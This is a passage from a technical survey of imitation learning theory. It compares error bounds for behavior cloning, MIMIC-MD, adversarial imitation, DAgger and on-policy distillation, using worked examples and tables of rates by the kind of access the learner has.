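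2. In every state except $b$, exactly one action is correct at each step. It earns a reward of 1, and the next state is a new draw from the same distribution.
3. Every other action earns nothing and leads to $b$. The bad state is absorbing, which means that no action leads out of it, and it never gives any reward.
4. A random draw decides which action is correct, independently for each state and each step. The expert always takes the correct action.

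The expert earns all $H$ units and never visits $b$. The random draw in the last rule ensures that no algorithm can succeed by having the right answers built in. If an algorithm loses a certain amount on average over all the draws, it loses at least that much on some draw, and that draw is the hard problem for this algorithm.

Over $N$ recordings, a given rare state turns up at a given step slightly less than once on average. With probability about $1/e$, or 37%, it does not turn up at all. In a new episode, the probability that the state at a given step is one of those missing from the recordings for that step is therefore

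$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{|S|-2}{e\,(N+1)}.$$

In such a state, all $|A|$ actions are equally likely to be correct given the recordings, and the learner does not know where any of them leads. Whichever action it picks is wrong with probability $1 - 1/|A|$, which is at least one half. If it picks wrong, it loses the reward for that step and all later ones.

So at each step the learner has a probability of order $|S|/N$ of making a mistake it never recovers from. The previous section's analysis of this case applies with $\epsilon$ replaced by $|S|/N$, and the expected loss is of order $\min\{H, |S|H^2/N\}$. The formal proof uses the first half of the episode, where the learner meets an unrecorded state with probability at least $1-(1-\gamma)^{\lfloor H/2 \rfloor}$. A wrong guess there adds roughly $H/2$ or more to its loss.

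With 100 states and 10,000 episodes, 98 of the states are rare, and on average the recordings miss about 36 of them at each step. The missed states have a combined probability of 0.0036. If there are two actions, a guess is wrong half the time, so the probability of a fatal mistake is 0.0018 per step. No learner can do better than to copy where it can and guess elsewhere. The table compares the average loss of such a learner with the guarantee for copying.

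| Horizon $H$ | Average loss of the best learner on the hard problems | Guarantee for copying, $\min\{H, \tfrac{4}{9}\lvert S\rvert H^2/N\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 200 | 32 | 178 |
| 1,000 | 537 | 1,000 |

The two columns differ by a factor of about five until the guarantee reaches its cap. Much of that gap comes from simplifications in the bound. With many actions, a guess is almost always wrong, which raises the loss at 50 steps to 4.3 units. The more careful version of the upper bound was 4.7, so a better algorithm could gain little on a problem of this size.

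Later papers often state the result as the number of demonstrations needed. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists it as order $|S|H^2/\varepsilon$ episodes for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. Viano and colleagues reuse the idea of spreading a little probability over many rare starting states to prove a new lower bound, which again relies on starting states where the learner has no expert guidance.

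### Why asking the expert does not help here

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$ still holds on the same family of problems when the learner can ask for the answers it lacks in some states. Here $N$ counts training episodes in the active setting described earlier.

If the learner follows the expert's answer, it moves to a newly drawn state and gets another useful answer. Any other action sends it to $b$ for the rest of the episode, where the expert's answers are useless because all actions have the same effect. If the learner departs from the expert's advice at step 10 of a training episode, for example, it learns nothing from that episode about later steps, so it ends up with fewer than $N$ useful answers for each of them. It therefore learns the most by following the expert in every episode, which produces exactly the $N$ demonstrations that the no-interaction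 learner receives.

The learner also cannot seek out the states it knows least about. After a correct action, the next state is a new draw from the same distribution, so no action makes a rare state more likely to come up.

DAgger and similar algorithms therefore cannot improve on behavior cloning in the worst case. They usually benefit from having the expert show the learner how to recover from its own mistakes, but in these problems recovery is impossible. Rajaraman and colleagues caution that this does not make behavior cloning the better choice on the more structured problems that occur in practice, where they consider it plausible that algorithms that query the expert do better.

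### How far the construction reaches

The hard problem changes with the size of the dataset, because its rare states have probability $1/(N+1)$. On any fixed problem with finitely many states, the missing mass eventually falls much faster than $1/N$. If the rare states keep a probability of 1/10,001 while the dataset grows from 10,000 to 100,000 episodes, the probability of meeting an unrecorded state at a given step falls from 0.0036 to about 0.0000004. That is a factor of roughly 8,000, while the general bound falls by a factor of ten. The rate $|S|H^2/N$ can be guaranteed without knowing how often the expert visits each state, but it does not predict how performance improves as recordings of a particular task accumulate.

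The construction also makes every mistake lose as much reward as possible. Few real tasks are like this at every step. If the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little loss of reward, a property known as recoverability, the lower bound for learners that query the expert would no longer hold.

Another assumption is that the expert's choices at different steps are unrelated. If the correct action in a state were instead the same at every step, a rare state would have $NH$ chances to appear in the recordings rather than $N$. With 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, the recordings would miss it with probability about $e^{-50}$, and the learner would almost never have to guess. If the states were made $H$ times rarer, some would again go unrecorded, but the learner would meet an unrecorded state $H$ times less often, and its loss would be of order $|S|H/N$. This is the right order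 for stationary policies, since Foster and colleagues prove an upper bound for behavior cloning that matches it up to logarithmic factors. One of the two factors of $H$ in the tabular rate therefore arises because the learner has a separate rule to learn for every step.

The analysis also assumes that states are unrelated, so knowing the correct action in one rare state doesn't help in another, however similar they are. For the camera-guided toy car described earlier, almost every new frame differs in some pixel from all the recorded ones. In a table of frames, the missing mass would therefore be close to 1, and the guarantee would not rule out the car losing all of its reward. The car could drive only because its network generalizes from similar frames. A useful guarantee for such a learner has to measure the difficulty of the task by something other than the number of states.

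If there are infinitely many states, the tabular approach gives no general rate, even when the states can be listed one by one. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of numbers decreasing to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution whose expected missing mass stays above the sequence at every sample size. A copying learner would still improve as it saw more episodes, but we could not know in advance how fast.

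The lower bound holds only if the learner does not know the dynamics. If it knew them, it could find the correct action in every state of the hard problem without any recordings, because the correct action is the only one that does not lead to $b$.

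## What knowing the dynamics or querying the expert adds

A learner that knows the dynamics can work out where every action leads, including actions the expert never took. That solves the hard problem above, but other problems stay hard. Rajaraman and colleagues describe one in which no action changes the state, so the learner spends the whole episode in its starting state, where only the expert's action earns a reward. If the recordings lack that state, knowing the dynamics does not help, and the learner loses a large share of the $H$ available units of reward. With rare starting states as before, this happens with probability of order $|S|/N$, so every algorithm loses order $|S|H/N$ on some problem of this type. Knowing the dynamics can therefore remove at most one of the two factors of $H$ in the no-interaction rate, $|S|H^2/N$.

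### Known transitions

Behavior cloning cannot use knowledge of the dynamics, since they do not affect how it compares policies. To choose among the policies that copy the recordings, the learner needs another criterion. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called MIMIC-MD ("MD" stands for minimum distance), which compares the states each policy would visit with those the expert visited.

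1. Split the recordings at random into two halves, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert in every state that $D_1$ contains at that step.
3. In $D_2$, find the episodes that enter a state missing from $D_1$. For each later step, count how often these episodes are in each state and take each action.
4. Use the known dynamics to compute the same frequencies for each candidate policy, and choose the policy whose frequencies differ least from the counts.

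The learner behaves exactly like the expert as long as it stays in states that appear in $D_1$, the first half of the data, so the two can differ only in episodes that leave those states. $D_1$ contains no such episodes, which is why the second half is necessary. If a state is missing from both halves, the learner has no action to copy there, but it can still compute which action would bring it back to the states where the expert usually ended up.

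*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier*, the 2021 follow-up, gives a short derivation of the error. By step $t$, the expert has entered a state missing from the recordings with probability at most of order $|S|t/N$, since each step adds at most about $|S|/N$. Call this probability $m_t$. If the true frequency of a state is $p$, its frequency in $N$ recordings is typically off by about $\sqrt{p/N}$. For $|S|$ states whose frequencies add up to $m_t$, the errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{|S|\,m_t/N}$. Each unit of error can cost one unit of reward at that step, so the loss over the episode is at most of order

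$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\,t}{N}} \;=\; \frac{|S|}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sqrt{t} \;\lesssim\; \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N}.$$

A learner that matched all of the expert's visits, including those in familiar states, would have $m_t = 1$ at every step. Its loss would be of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$, which grows only linearly with the horizon but falls slowly with more data. MIMIC-MD achieves the smaller of the two bounds. The table shows the three rates for 100 states and 50 steps, with all constants set to 1 and losses capped at 50 units.

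| Recorded episodes | Copying | Matching all visits | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.035 |

The matching step originally required minimizing an expression of degree $H$ in the policy's action probabilities, which is intractable in general. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can be written as a convex program, solvable in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The learner can also use an approximate model of the dynamics, such as a good simulator, but this adds an error that depends on how inaccurate the model is.

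### Why the exponent stays at 3/2

The same 2021 paper shows that no algorithm can improve the dependence on $H$ in general. Its example has four states. Nearly every episode starts in state 1 and moves from there to state 2 with probability $1/N$ at each step. In state 2 the expert takes either a red action, which leads to state 3, or a blue one, which leads to state 4. The episode then remains in that state. The reward is 1 per step in state 3 and 0 in state 4. The expert always chooses the same color at a given step, but the colors at different steps are unrelated.

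A learner given the rewards would always choose red. Without them, it must allow for the possibility that state 4 is the rewarded one. If it guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ under both reward functions, it must reach state 3 about as often as the expert does, and its own value estimates the expert's value to within $\varepsilon$. Imitation is therefore at least as hard as estimating the expert's value.

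That estimate cannot be very accurate. At any given step, there is about a 37% chance that the recordings contain no visit to state 2, which leaves the expert's color at that step unknown. Each unknown color changes the probability of being in state 3 by about $1/N$. The number of unknown colors by step $t$ is proportional to $t$, and their effects add up like coin tosses worth $1/N$ each, so their total is typically off by about $\sqrt{t}/N$. Summing these errors over the episode gives a total of about $H^{3/2}/N$.

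The formal theorem covers problems with only three states. For every learner, it gives a problem on which the loss is at least of order $H^{3/2}/N$ with some constant probability. With two states, MIMIC-MD's loss is nearly linear in $H$. The lower bound lacks the upper bound's factor of $|S|$, so a gap remains between them. The lower bound also concerns individual datasets, and a learner that loses on some datasets may gain on others.

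On the four-state problem, a simple rule is nearly right on average. If the recordings contain five visits to state 2 and the expert chose red in three of them, the learner chooses red there with probability 3/5 at every step. Averaged over datasets, it reaches state 3 as often as the expert does, to within order $1/N$. If the expert is also known to be optimal, the learner can never outperform it, so losses on some datasets cannot be offset by gains on others. A small average loss therefore means a small loss on most datasets, of order $H/N$ up to logarithms. The same assumption does not help in the no-interaction setting, because the expert in the hard problem already gets the maximum reward. The paper extends the rule to any single target state in any problem. It leaves open whether one policy can do this for all states at once, which would reduce the average loss to $|S|H/N$.

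### Acting in the environment without the expert

Outside simulators and games, a learner rarely has the transition probabilities written down. It may still be able to run its policy and see which states it reaches. Most methods that use this kind of access try to make the learner's visits resemble the expert's. With $D$ for the recordings, the usual objective is

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{f} \; \left( \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} f_t(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} f_t(s_t, a_t)\Big] \right).$$

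Here $f$ acts as a reward function. The program alternates between finding the $f$ that scores the recordings furthest above the learner and improving the policy under that $f$ by reinforcement learning. It stops when no $f$ scores the recordings much higher than the learner. Researchers call this adversarial imitation learning because the two steps work against each other. The best-known version is *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). It requires only an approximate match, because in a large environment the recordings miss most of what the expert might do, and an exact match would prevent the learner from ever doing those things.

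Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, give one example where matching works better than copying and one where it works worse. In the first, the expert's action always leads to a random state in a certain group, and the recordings miss some of those states. A copying learner has no data on what to do in the missed states, but a matching learner takes the action that leads back to the group, because any other action would take it somewhere the expert never went.

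In the other example, the expert's first action leads to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and the episode then stays there. Only $s_1$ gives a reward. Suppose that 54 of 100 recordings end up in $s_2$. A copying learner repeats the expert's action and loses nothing. A matching learner can reproduce the 54% more closely by sometimes taking a wrong first action that makes $s_2$ more likely. This slightly worsens the match at the first step but improves it at all the others. The learner then earns on average 0.04 units less than the expert at every remaining step, or about 2 units in an episode of 50. Such chance deviations shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the loss is of order $H/\sqrt{N}$. Training both learners and keeping the better one doesn't solve this, because a problem can contain both difficulties.

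Their remedy, replay estimation, extends the idea behind MIMIC-MD. The learner runs its cloned policy many times in a simulator and stops each run when it reaches a state where it cannot reliably predict the expert's action. These runs estimate how often the expert would visit familiar states, with much less noise than the demonstrations. The learner uses the demonstrations to estimate the rest, then trains a policy to match the combined estimate. In the tabular setting, this achieves the same rate as MIMIC-MD. It also works with neural networks if a separate model estimates how well the learner can predict the expert's action in each state. It improved the learned policies considerably on several simulated control tasks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) reaches the $H^{3/2}$ rate with TAIL, an adversarial algorithm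 whose basic form also assumes known transitions.

If the learner must discover the dynamics by acting, there are two costs to count: the expert's episodes and the learner's own. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, keep the first as low as with known transitions. Their algorithm, MB-TAIL, starts by exploring the environment without regard to any reward, until its model of the dynamics can predict the value of every policy under every reward function. It then imitates the expert inside the model. For a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and leaving out logarithms, it needs of order

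$$\frac{H^{3/2}|S|}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ expert episodes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^3|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ episodes of its own.}$$

With 100 states, two actions, 50 steps and a permitted loss of half a unit, these formulas give about 71,000 expert episodes, against 500,000 for copying. But the learner also needs some 10 billion episodes of its own. The best earlier algorithm, OAL, needs 50 times as many learner episodes, and more expert episodes than copying. These are worst-case figures without their constants, so they are a poor guide to any particular task. Still, they suggest that using so many learner episodes to save expert ones makes sense only where running an episode takes very little time or money, as in a fast simulator.

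*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* replaces the number of states in its bounds with measures of how many reward functions and dynamics the learner has to consider. The bounds on demonstrations and on the learner's own episodes both shrink when the total reward varies little from one episode to the next. The paper also proves a lower bound on the learner's own episodes, which its algorithm matches up to logarithmic factors when demonstrations are scarce. In this analysis, the learner uses demonstrations to identify the reward and interaction to learn the dynamics, so more of one does not simply replace the other.

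### Asking the expert

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) uses the expert differently. The version that often works best, according to Ross and colleagues, proceeds as follows.

1. The expert performs some episodes, and the learner trains on them as in behavior cloning.
2. The learner runs its current policy.
3. The expert labels every state that the learner reached with the action it would have taken there.
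4. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

When a car drifts toward the edge of the road in the first round, the expert labels the views it sees there with the steering needed to bring it back. In a more general version, the expert also takes the controls part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states later policies will never reach. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

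The learner keeps its old data because training on everything so far does almost as well on average, under suitable conditions, as the best fixed policy in hindsight. This result comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated predictions when the data may change from round to round. Each round's loss is measured on the states that the current policy visits, so if some fixed policy has a low loss over all rounds, at least one of the learner's policies must have a low loss on its own states.

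How much this is worth depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $Q_t^*(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes all later decisions. Let $V_t^*(s)$ be the same quantity when the expert also makes the decision at step $t$. A problem is $\mu$-recoverable if

$$V_t^*(s) - Q_t^*(s,a) \;\le\; \mu \qquad \text{for all } t, s \text{ and } a.$$

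Suppose a car receives one unit of reward for each step in its lane, and one wrong turn of the wheel puts it on the shoulder, where even the expert would lose four units before getting back. Then $\mu$ is 4, whether the episode lasts 50 steps or 2,000. If the road runs along a cliff, a single mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, and $\mu$ is close to $H$. In Kääriäinen's labeling example, $\mu$ is 1, because the expert gives the right label whatever the previous label was.

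Let $\epsilon$ now be the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's loss is at most $\mu \epsilon H$. The proof uses a chain of hybrid policies, like the one described earlier for stochastic experts, but here the learner controls the first part of the episode and the expert controls the rest. Neighboring hybrids differ at one step, and the expert takes over immediately afterward, so a mistake at that step adds at most $\mu$ to the loss. Summing over the $H$ steps gives the bound. In the earlier chain, the learner took over after that step, so a mistake could lead to the maximum loss on every remaining step.

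Like the original reduction, this result does not say how small $\epsilon$ can be. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, show that a learner that can query the expert for $N$ episodes can bring it down to order $|S|/N$. Its loss is then at most of order

$$\frac{\mu |S| H}{N}.$$

With 100 states, 50 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\mu = 4$, this comes to 2 units, compared with 25 for copying (again with constants set to 1). No algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the hard problem with the bad state $b$, but multiplies all its rewards by $\mu/H$ so that a learner can lose at most $\mu$.

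In the worst case, recoverability alone does not make a task easier for a learner without interaction. The same paper modifies the hard problem, which Rajaraman and colleagues also call the "reset cliff", by adding one action in $b$ that leads back out. The expert knows this action, so $\mu$ can be as low as 1. But the expert never enters $b$, so the recordings never show the way out. If there are at least $H$ actions to choose from, a learner without interaction will probably not find the right one in time, and its loss is still of order $|S|H^2/N$. (With only two actions, random guessing would get it out after two steps on average, which is why the theorem needs many actions.) A learner that can query the expert needs to fall into $b$ only occasionally during training to learn how to leave.

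Each of the $N$ episodes may require the expert to label all $H$ states, so it matters what one counts. If one policy applies at every step, Foster and colleagues show that querying need not reduce the number of expert episodes even with $\mu = 1$. Their result holds even if only episodes with at least one question count. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their variant of DAgger, STAGGER, asks about a single randomly chosen state per episode. With $n$ labels, a finite policy class $\Pi$ containing a deterministic expert, and dense rewards, the two guarantees are of order

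$$\frac{\mu H \log|\Pi|}{n} \;\text{ for STAGGER} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{n} \;\text{ for behavior cloning.}$$

By this measure, one expert answer is worth up to $H/\mu$ recorded decisions. In four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per episode, STAGGER often matched or beat behavior cloning while using half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. An expert may charge more per label to judge isolated states than to perform the task, and the advantage disappears if the ratio of those prices approaches $H/\mu$.

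In some problems, the learner needs to query the expert even if it knows the dynamics exactly. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, study two-player games in which the recordings show both players following equilibrium strategies, so neither could gain by changing strategy alone. A new opponent may play differently and lead the game into positions that never occur in the recordings. For every algorithm without interaction, there is a game in which such an opponent can exploit the learned strategy, even with unlimited recordings and known dynamics. If the learner can query the expert, polynomially many queries in the size of the game and the desired accuracy are enough.

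### On-policy distillation

When the expert is itself a language model, asking it questions is comparatively cheap. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that response. The student then trains to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. With $p$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, one version of the objective is

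$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\Big( p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big) \right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses would instead use the teacher's text as the context.

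*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows how on-policy distillation corresponds to DAgger. The teacher is the expert, the student is the learner, and the states are the beginnings of the student's own responses. The teacher supplies a distribution over actions rather than one correct action. If the student also keeps training on its earlier responses, the training problem in each round is the same as DAgger's. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for on-policy distillation when the expert's feedback is noisy.

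Recoverability applies here too. Suppose the student makes a sign error halfway through a calculation. If the teacher, continuing from that point, would correct the error, then the error does little harm and the student can learn to make the correction. If the teacher would carry the wrong sign through to the end, the student can't learn how to recover from the teacher's probabilities.

### Rates by type of access

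The table below covers a deterministic expert and policies that may differ at each step. It omits constants, logarithms and the cap at the maximum reward. $N$ is the number of recorded expert episodes or, for learners that query the expert, the number of episodes in which they can query. A learner that knows the dynamics can simulate the environment, so the lower bounds for known transitions also apply to a learner that can only act in the environment.

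| Access | Best known guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$, even with $\mu = 1$ if there are at least $H$ actions |
| Recordings and known transitions | The smaller of $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/N$ and $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}$ | $\lvert S\rvert H/N$ on average; $H^{3/2}/N$ with constant probability |
| Recordings and acting in the environment | $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/N$, given enough episodes of its own | As for known transitions |
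| Querying the expert, any problem | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ |
| Querying the expert, $\mu$-recoverable problems | $\mu\lvert S\rvert H/N$ | $\mu\lvert S\rvert H/N$ |

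## General policy classes and the role of the loss function

A guarantee that depends on the number of states is of little use to a learner like the toy car, for which almost every camera frame is new. Foster and colleagues instead measure the difficulty of a task by the size of the policy class $\Pi$. For deterministic experts, they prove that behavior cloning with the log loss falls short of the expert's expected total reward by at most order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $n$ is the number of recorded episodes (the $N$ of earlier sections). With dense rewards, $R = H$, so this gap grows only linearly with the horizon $H$ as long as $|\Pi|$ does not depend on $H$. The result assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy (realizability).

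Developers now use this training objective for long tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a common way to train agents that work through a text terminal. A stronger model performs the tasks, and the student minimizes the log loss on each of the stronger model's actions, given the session so far. The student uses the same weights at every step, which is the condition that matters.

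### Log loss compares whole episodes

As shown earlier, the policy with the smallest log loss is the one that makes the recordings most probable, so minimizing log loss is maximum likelihood estimation. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution over whole episodes when $\pi$ is in control. The recordings are $n$ independent draws from $P^{\pi^*}$, and the learner picks the best-fitting of $|\Pi|$ candidate distributions. Each episode counts as one draw, regardless of its length.

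The analysis measures how far the learner's distribution is from the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{o} \left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all possible episodes $o$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no episode is possible under both.

A policy far from the expert is unlikely to fit the recordings as well as the expert's own policy does. To see this, take a policy $\pi$ at squared distance $D^2$ from the expert, divide the probability of the recordings under $\pi$ by their probability under $\pi^*$, and take the square root. For a single episode, the average of this quantity is

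$$\sum_o \sqrt{P^{\pi}(o)\,P^{\pi^*}(o)} \;=\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2.$$

For $n$ independent episodes it is $(1 - D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. The policy $\pi$ fits at least as well as $\pi^*$ only if the ratio is 1 or more. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity with a small average is rarely large), the probability of this is also at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Adding up over all $|\Pi|$ candidates and setting the total equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's choice satisfies

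$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The argument needs realizability, because the selected policy is guaranteed to fit at least as well as $\pi^*$ only if $\pi^*$ is in the policy class. The argument does not involve $H$.

### From distance to lost reward

Suppose the expert is in control, and the learner's policy also picks an action in each state the expert reaches. Let $q$ be the probability that their choices differ at least once in the episode. Now suppose the learner is in control and the expert's policy picks actions alongside it. Because of distribution shift, one might expect disagreement to be much more likely in this second case.

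In fact the two probabilities are the same. The probability that the policies agree all the way through is

$$1 - q \;=\; \sum_{s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H} \rho(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi^*_t(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{H-1} P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and swapping $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ leaves this expression unchanged. As long as both policies choose the same action, it makes no difference which of them moves the environment. Distribution shift begins only after the first disagreement, and $q$ does not depend on anything that happens after that.

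The error rate per decision can differ between the expert's states and the learner's. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, it is 0.1% on the expert's states and 10% on the learner's, but the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is 10% whichever of them is acting.

Two more steps connect $q$ to the reward and to the Hellinger distance.

1. Divide the expert's episodes into those where the learner would agree throughout and those where it would not. The learner produces the agreeing episodes with the same probability when it is in control, so it earns the same reward from them. The expert earns at most $R$ in each of the others, which have total probability $q$. The learner therefore loses at most $Rq$.
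2. Put the learner in control. Any episode in which it departs from a deterministic expert has probability zero under $P^{\pi^*}$, so it adds its full probability under $P^{\hat\pi}$ to the sum that defines $D_H^2$. These episodes have total probability $q$, so $q \le D_H^2$.

Foster and colleagues prove the second step by way of another distance and get $q \le 4D_H^2$, which is looser than necessary. Their theorem is accordingly

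$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 4R \cdot D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big),$$

and together with the bound on the distance it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because the bound uses the squared distance, halving the loss requires twice as many recordings. A bound in terms of the unsquared distance, which shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, would require four times as many. The second step fails for an expert that acts at random, because such an expert can disagree even with a perfect copy of itself. The guarantee also depends on clean recordings. If random errors corrupt the expert's actions, the corresponding bound in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* grows exponentially with $H$ once errors are common enough to affect most episodes.

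### Why the older argument gave an extra factor of $H$

The standard analysis of behavior cloning first bounds the error rate per decision, $\epsilon$, by order $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplies by $RH$. With dense rewards, this gives a bound of order $H^2\log|\Pi|/n$. Foster and colleagues note that neither step can be improved in general. Even with only two policies in $\Pi$, the error rate need not fall as episodes get longer, and Ross and Bagnell's example shows that the multiplication by $RH$ can be exact.

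However, these two worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in one of every 1,000 expert episodes, each lasting 100 steps. If it disagrees at every step of that episode, $\epsilon$ is 1/1,000, and multiplying by $RH$ gives a bound of $R/10$. The true loss is at most $R/1{,}000$, because the learner can only lose the reward of one episode in 1,000. If it disagrees at just one step, $\epsilon$ is only 1/100,000, and multiplying by $RH$ gives the correct bound, $R/1{,}000$. Directly bounding the probability of any disagreement in an episode avoids combining the two worst cases.

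### One policy for every step, or a separate one for each

Take 100 states, two actions, $H = R = 50$, 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$. If the same rule applies at every step, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, and $\log|\Pi|$ is 69.3. The guarantee is then

$$8 \times 50 \times \frac{\log(2 \times 2^{100}/0.05)}{10{,}000} \;\approx\; 2.9$$

units of reward. If each step has its own rule, there are $2^{5{,}000}$ policies, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 3,466, and the same formula gives 139 units, far more than the 50 available. The tabular bound from the section on countable states does better here, at about 11 units, because it makes use of the structure of the table.

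The linear guarantee does not conflict with the tabular lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$, because $\log|\Pi|$ is itself proportional to $H$ when the policy has a separate rule for every step.

| Horizon ($H = R$) | Guarantee for a rule shared across steps | Tabular guarantee for a separate rule at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 44 |
| 200 | 12 | 178 |

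The comparison is rough because the middle column holds for at least 95% of datasets, while the right-hand column is an average over datasets. At 10 steps the tabular bound is smaller only because its constant is smaller. For a task with a single pass-or-fail mark, $R = 1$, and the shared rule falls short of the expert's pass rate by at most 5.8 percentage points at any horizon.

Foster and colleagues consider policies that choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\langle \phi_t(s,a),\, \theta\rangle}$. The features $\phi_t$ can change from step to step, but the $d$ weights in $\theta$ are the same throughout, so a shared policy may still behave differently at different steps. Because this class is infinite, they replace $|\Pi|$ with the number of policies needed to approximate every member closely. The approximation has to get finer as $H$ grows, which adds only a logarithmic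 dependence on $H$, and the loss is of order $Rd/n$ up to logarithmic factors. For richer classes that no fixed number of weights can describe, the dependence on $H$ could be polynomial.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for a real neural network. A network with a million 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 million. Even with $R = 1$, the guarantee would be vacuous with fewer than about 89 million recordings. Networks learn from far fewer, so counting their settings must greatly overstate how much data they need. The inequality $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 4R \cdot D_H^2$ is more relevant because it applies to any learned policy, however it was trained. If a network comes close to the expert's distribution over whole episodes, a long horizon adds no loss beyond its effect on $R$.

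### How much the choice of loss matters

Foster and colleagues present their result as a benefit of the log loss, but in the simplest case the 0-1 loss does equally well. Suppose that $\Pi$ contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's. Both losses then select a policy that never contradicts the recordings. A policy with disagreement probability $q$ gets through all $n$ recordings without a contradiction with probability $(1-q)^n \le e^{-nq}$. Adding up over $\Pi$ as before gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

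$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the example with 100 states, this comes to 0.36 units, so most of the 2.9 above comes from loose constants. Foster and colleagues also prove this result, up to a constant factor. In this case, the improvement on the $H^2$ bound is due entirely to the new analysis.

They argue that the log loss is more robust when training stops short of the best fit, but their guarantees for the two losses depend on the horizon in much the same way once the losses are in matching units. If the learner's 0-1 loss is above the minimum by $\varepsilon$, its reward can fall short by $RH\varepsilon$. If its log loss is above the minimum by $\varepsilon$, the shortfall increases only by order $R\varepsilon$. The extra factor of $H$ appears because their 0-1 loss is an average per decision, while their log loss is a total per episode. When $H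 = 100$, an excess of 0.001 wrong actions per decision is 0.1 per episode, and $RH\varepsilon$ is $R$ times 0.1.

The log loss has two clearer advantages. It can fit an expert that acts at random, and it is far easier to minimize than the number of wrong actions, which usually stays the same when a network's weights change slightly and so gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement.

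### A lower bound that includes interactive learners

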